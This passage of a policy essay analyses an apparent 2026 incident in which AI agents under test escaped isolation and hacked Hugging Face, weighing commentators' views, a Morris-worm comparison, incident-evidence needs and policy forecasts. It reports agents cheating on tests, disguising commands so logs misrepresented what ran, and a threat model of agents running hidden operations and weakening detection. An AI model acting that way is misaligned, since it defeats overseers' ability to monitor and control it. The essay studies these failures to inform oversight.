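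Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, says that people in the industry had long expected a hack like this and that nobody knows how to prevent one. By that summer the White House was in effect requiring safety tests before a company released a powerful model. Toner points out that these tests don't address models that companies use internally before release, and suggests running the same tests on a company's best internal model every quarter. She also suggests perhaps later placing government examiners inside AI companies, as bank regulators do with banks.

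The July attack is a clear example of this gap, since one of the models was unreleased. But the agents escaped during a test of dangerous abilities, so more frequent tests could lead to more escapes unless isolation improves first. Toner's pessimism about prevention applies better to training than to isolation, because researchers do not know how to train an agent that never cheats, but engineers know a good deal about keeping a computer off the internet.

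In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier considers most attempts at control futile. Kill switches, export controls and limits on who may use a model generally don't work beyond a country's borders, and they can't affect a model someone has already downloaded. Schneier estimates that American companies are a few months ahead. The limits also hurt defenders, including Hugging Face, which had to analyze the attack with a Chinese model. Schneier therefore wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

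He is right about defenders' access, but the argument against controls is too sweeping, because a rule on how OpenAI isolates its tests would work even if China ignored it. A few months can also be valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future warns that the head start is shrinking and that anyone waiting for the first criminal copycat is wasting it.

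Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, draws the most alarming conclusion, that the events of July might be the last clear warning. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, agents had disguised commands so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, but the same trick could fool a person. Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks they could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and bring newer models into the operation.

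Agents that can hide their actions may not try to, and the July agents rarely tried to deceive people. Cotra's timing may well be wrong, but her argument still implies that a year with few reported incidents could mean either that companies had solved the problem or that they had stopped noticing it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. None gives a reason to oppose strictly isolating dangerous tests or promptly reporting when the isolation fails, and Klonick's and Toner's proposals come closest to requiring both. The accounts disagree mainly about whether to restrict the models themselves. Schneier's case against restrictions gets stronger as open models improve, but more capable agents strengthen Cotra's case for acting early.

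### Where the comparison with the Morris worm fails

Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, called the July attack the most consequential hack since the Morris worm, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Schneier asked how the two differed, since both were experiments that escaped from the lab. They differ in at least six ways, most of which favor a stronger response than in 1988.

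**A company ran the experiment.** Morris was a student who could not have paid for the damage, so punishment was the main way to hold him responsible. OpenAI can compensate its victims and afford better isolation, which favors civil liability and safety duties for the company over prosecuting its engineers. Schneier also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. If so, the reaction depends too much on who caused the incident, which is a reason to define in advance which incidents must be reported.

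**Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models.** Inspectors could realistically visit every one, whereas in 1988 nobody could give orders to the whole internet. This favors binding rules for those companies, at least for now. As open models catch up, more people will be able to run dangerous agents, and rules for those companies will cover less of the risk.

**Incidents recur faster with AI agents.** Another break-in did follow the Morris worm within four weeks. But OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times, and the Governor of California counts dozens of recent escapes in which models exploited flaws in other systems. If serious escapes happen independently about four times a year and nothing improves, the chance of a year without one is only about 2%. Regulators could learn within a year or so whether a rule works, if companies detect and report escapes.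 This favors a short law with technical standards that officials can revise over one that tries to settle everything at once.

**It is not clear that anyone intended the break-in.** Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The likely reason is that OpenAI's staff, unlike Morris, apparently did not intend the access. This favors rules that do not require proof of intent.

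**The victim depended on the attacker's disclosure.** Every machine the worm infected held a copy of it, so programmers at Berkeley and MIT could take it apart without Morris's help. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base, and reconstructed thousands of their actions. It had to infer their motive from this evidence, and thought they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Investigators who could read the agents' reasoning later found that most had a different motive.

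This favors compulsory reporting, but companies can only report attacks they detect. According to Reuters' sources, cited by Axios, OpenAI did not notice the attack until after the FBI had heard about it. The law therefore also needs to require monitoring, which SB 1386 did not do.

**Later incidents could do far more harm.** The Morris worm cost at most about $10 million by the more careful estimate. Axios lists hospitals, utilities, financial firms and communications systems among the organizations at risk as capable agents spread. Spending $1 billion a year on better isolation would be worth it if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point.

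Nobody can measure that chance, and inflated estimates of harm have encouraged overreactions before. The possibility of disaster is therefore a reason to act before it happens, but mainly with measures that would also have prevented or limited the July attack, since those are worth having even if the disaster never comes.

### The evidence investigators would need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a way to work out why an agent did harm. They divide the causes into system factors, which come from how a company trained and built the agent; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, meaning visible mistakes in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, makes decisions or acts. The last term does not imply that an agent has a humanlike mind. Their method was not written for the July attack, but it fits well:

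| Kind of cause | Example from July | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | A training run had rewarded complex cheating | Training records, a log of changes, and access to the same version of the model |
| Contextual factor | Some tasks may have been impossible, and a service for downloading software gave the agents a way out | The agents' instructions, their tools and permissions, and network records |
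| Cognitive error | The agents wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they got their answers | Everything the agents read, wrote and did, including their written reasoning |

Victims have almost none of this evidence. The public is also missing some of it, because OpenAI's August report left out the agents' instructions. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies put basic facts in the incident report and keep the sensitive material for investigators who ask for it. For a severe incident, investigators should be able to run the same model again under the same conditions. They would need more information than California's "short and plain statement" to complete such an investigation, though the statement would be enough to start one.

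*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on the advice of 23 experts to extend the list of records. It proposes adding what an agent stores in its memory, its messages to other agents, who gave it the task and whose permissions it used. It also proposes recording the freedom the agent was supposed to have and the freedom it actually had, which were very different in July. The list is mainly for attacks on agents, but the experts' description of an agent could also help explain attacks by agents.

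Records are useful only if they are accurate. The disguised commands in the July transcripts support Pustozerova and colleagues' advice to store logs in a form that nobody can secretly alter. A separate system should do the recording, because a log that the agent can edit is unreliable.

The records also have to be kept long enough. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If OpenAI had applied a 30-day limit to its tests, the evidence from late May would have been deleted before the attack began in July. EU law requires logs from some AI systems to be kept for at least six months, which would have been enough in this case. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually.

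More reporting also creates risks, because complete logs can contain private data and trade secrets, and an attacker might cause an incident just to force a competitor to reveal them. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish between the evidence a company keeps and the part it discloses. They also point out that the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems depends on harm, so a company might not have to report a compromised agent until someone is hurt. Europe's aviation rules show that a law can require reports and also protect the people who make them.

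### What to expect after a more harmful incident

Suppose that during 2027 an AI agent that nobody ordered to attack kills someone, causes more than $100 million in losses, or shuts down a hospital, bank or utility for at least a day. Suppose too that the public learns of the agent's role within a month. The probabilities below are rough judgments based on a few earlier cases:

| Expectation | Probability | Main reason | What would count against it |
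|---|---|---|---|
| A member of Congress introduces a new bill within two weeks | 95% | It took two days in July | Two weeks without one |
| The federal government restricts a particular model or company within three months | 65% | It can act without a new law | Only voluntary measures after three months |
| California requires reports on a wider range of losses of control within a year | 80% | The state has already published its recommendations | A veto, or a federal law that blocks the state |
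| Congress requires AI developers to report serious incidents within two years | 55% | Drafts exist, but lawmakers disagree about China and state laws | Two years without a statute |
| The main provisions of the first federal law come from proposals that existed by December 2026 | 90% | New proposals take longer to write than attention lasts | A central provision that nobody had proposed |
| More people use agents a year later than before the incident | 85% | Use kept growing after the earlier incidents | A fall in the number of active users |

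The government has already shown it can restrict a model quickly. Klonick reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. After a deadly incident, the White House would find it harder to offer another voluntary accord, because the companies involved would probably have signed the first one.

A federal statute is much less certain. Within a year of the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, Congress did pass a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report attacks, but officials then spent years writing the detailed rules. Rules for AI developers would probably take a similar time, so a law passed in 2028 might not produce its first report until the 2030s.

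Growth in the total number of agent users could hide a decline in particular uses. If an agent shut down a hospital, other hospitals would probably remove agents from their critical systems, much as browsers dropped ActiveX while the web kept growing.

All of these forecasts depend on people quickly finding out whose agent did the harm. If the agent ran on a downloaded model and nobody could trace its operator, there would be no company to restrict or sue. Pressure would probably shift to limiting open models, but such limits would burden many harmless users and could not recall the copies already downloaded. The risk of a poorly targeted response is probably highest in this case.

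The overall pattern would be in serious doubt if Congress passed a strong, binding law before any such disaster, because earlier cases suggest that an attack with so little lasting damage is not enough to prompt one. The pattern would be equally doubtful if companies still faced only voluntary commitments two years after an agent killed people.
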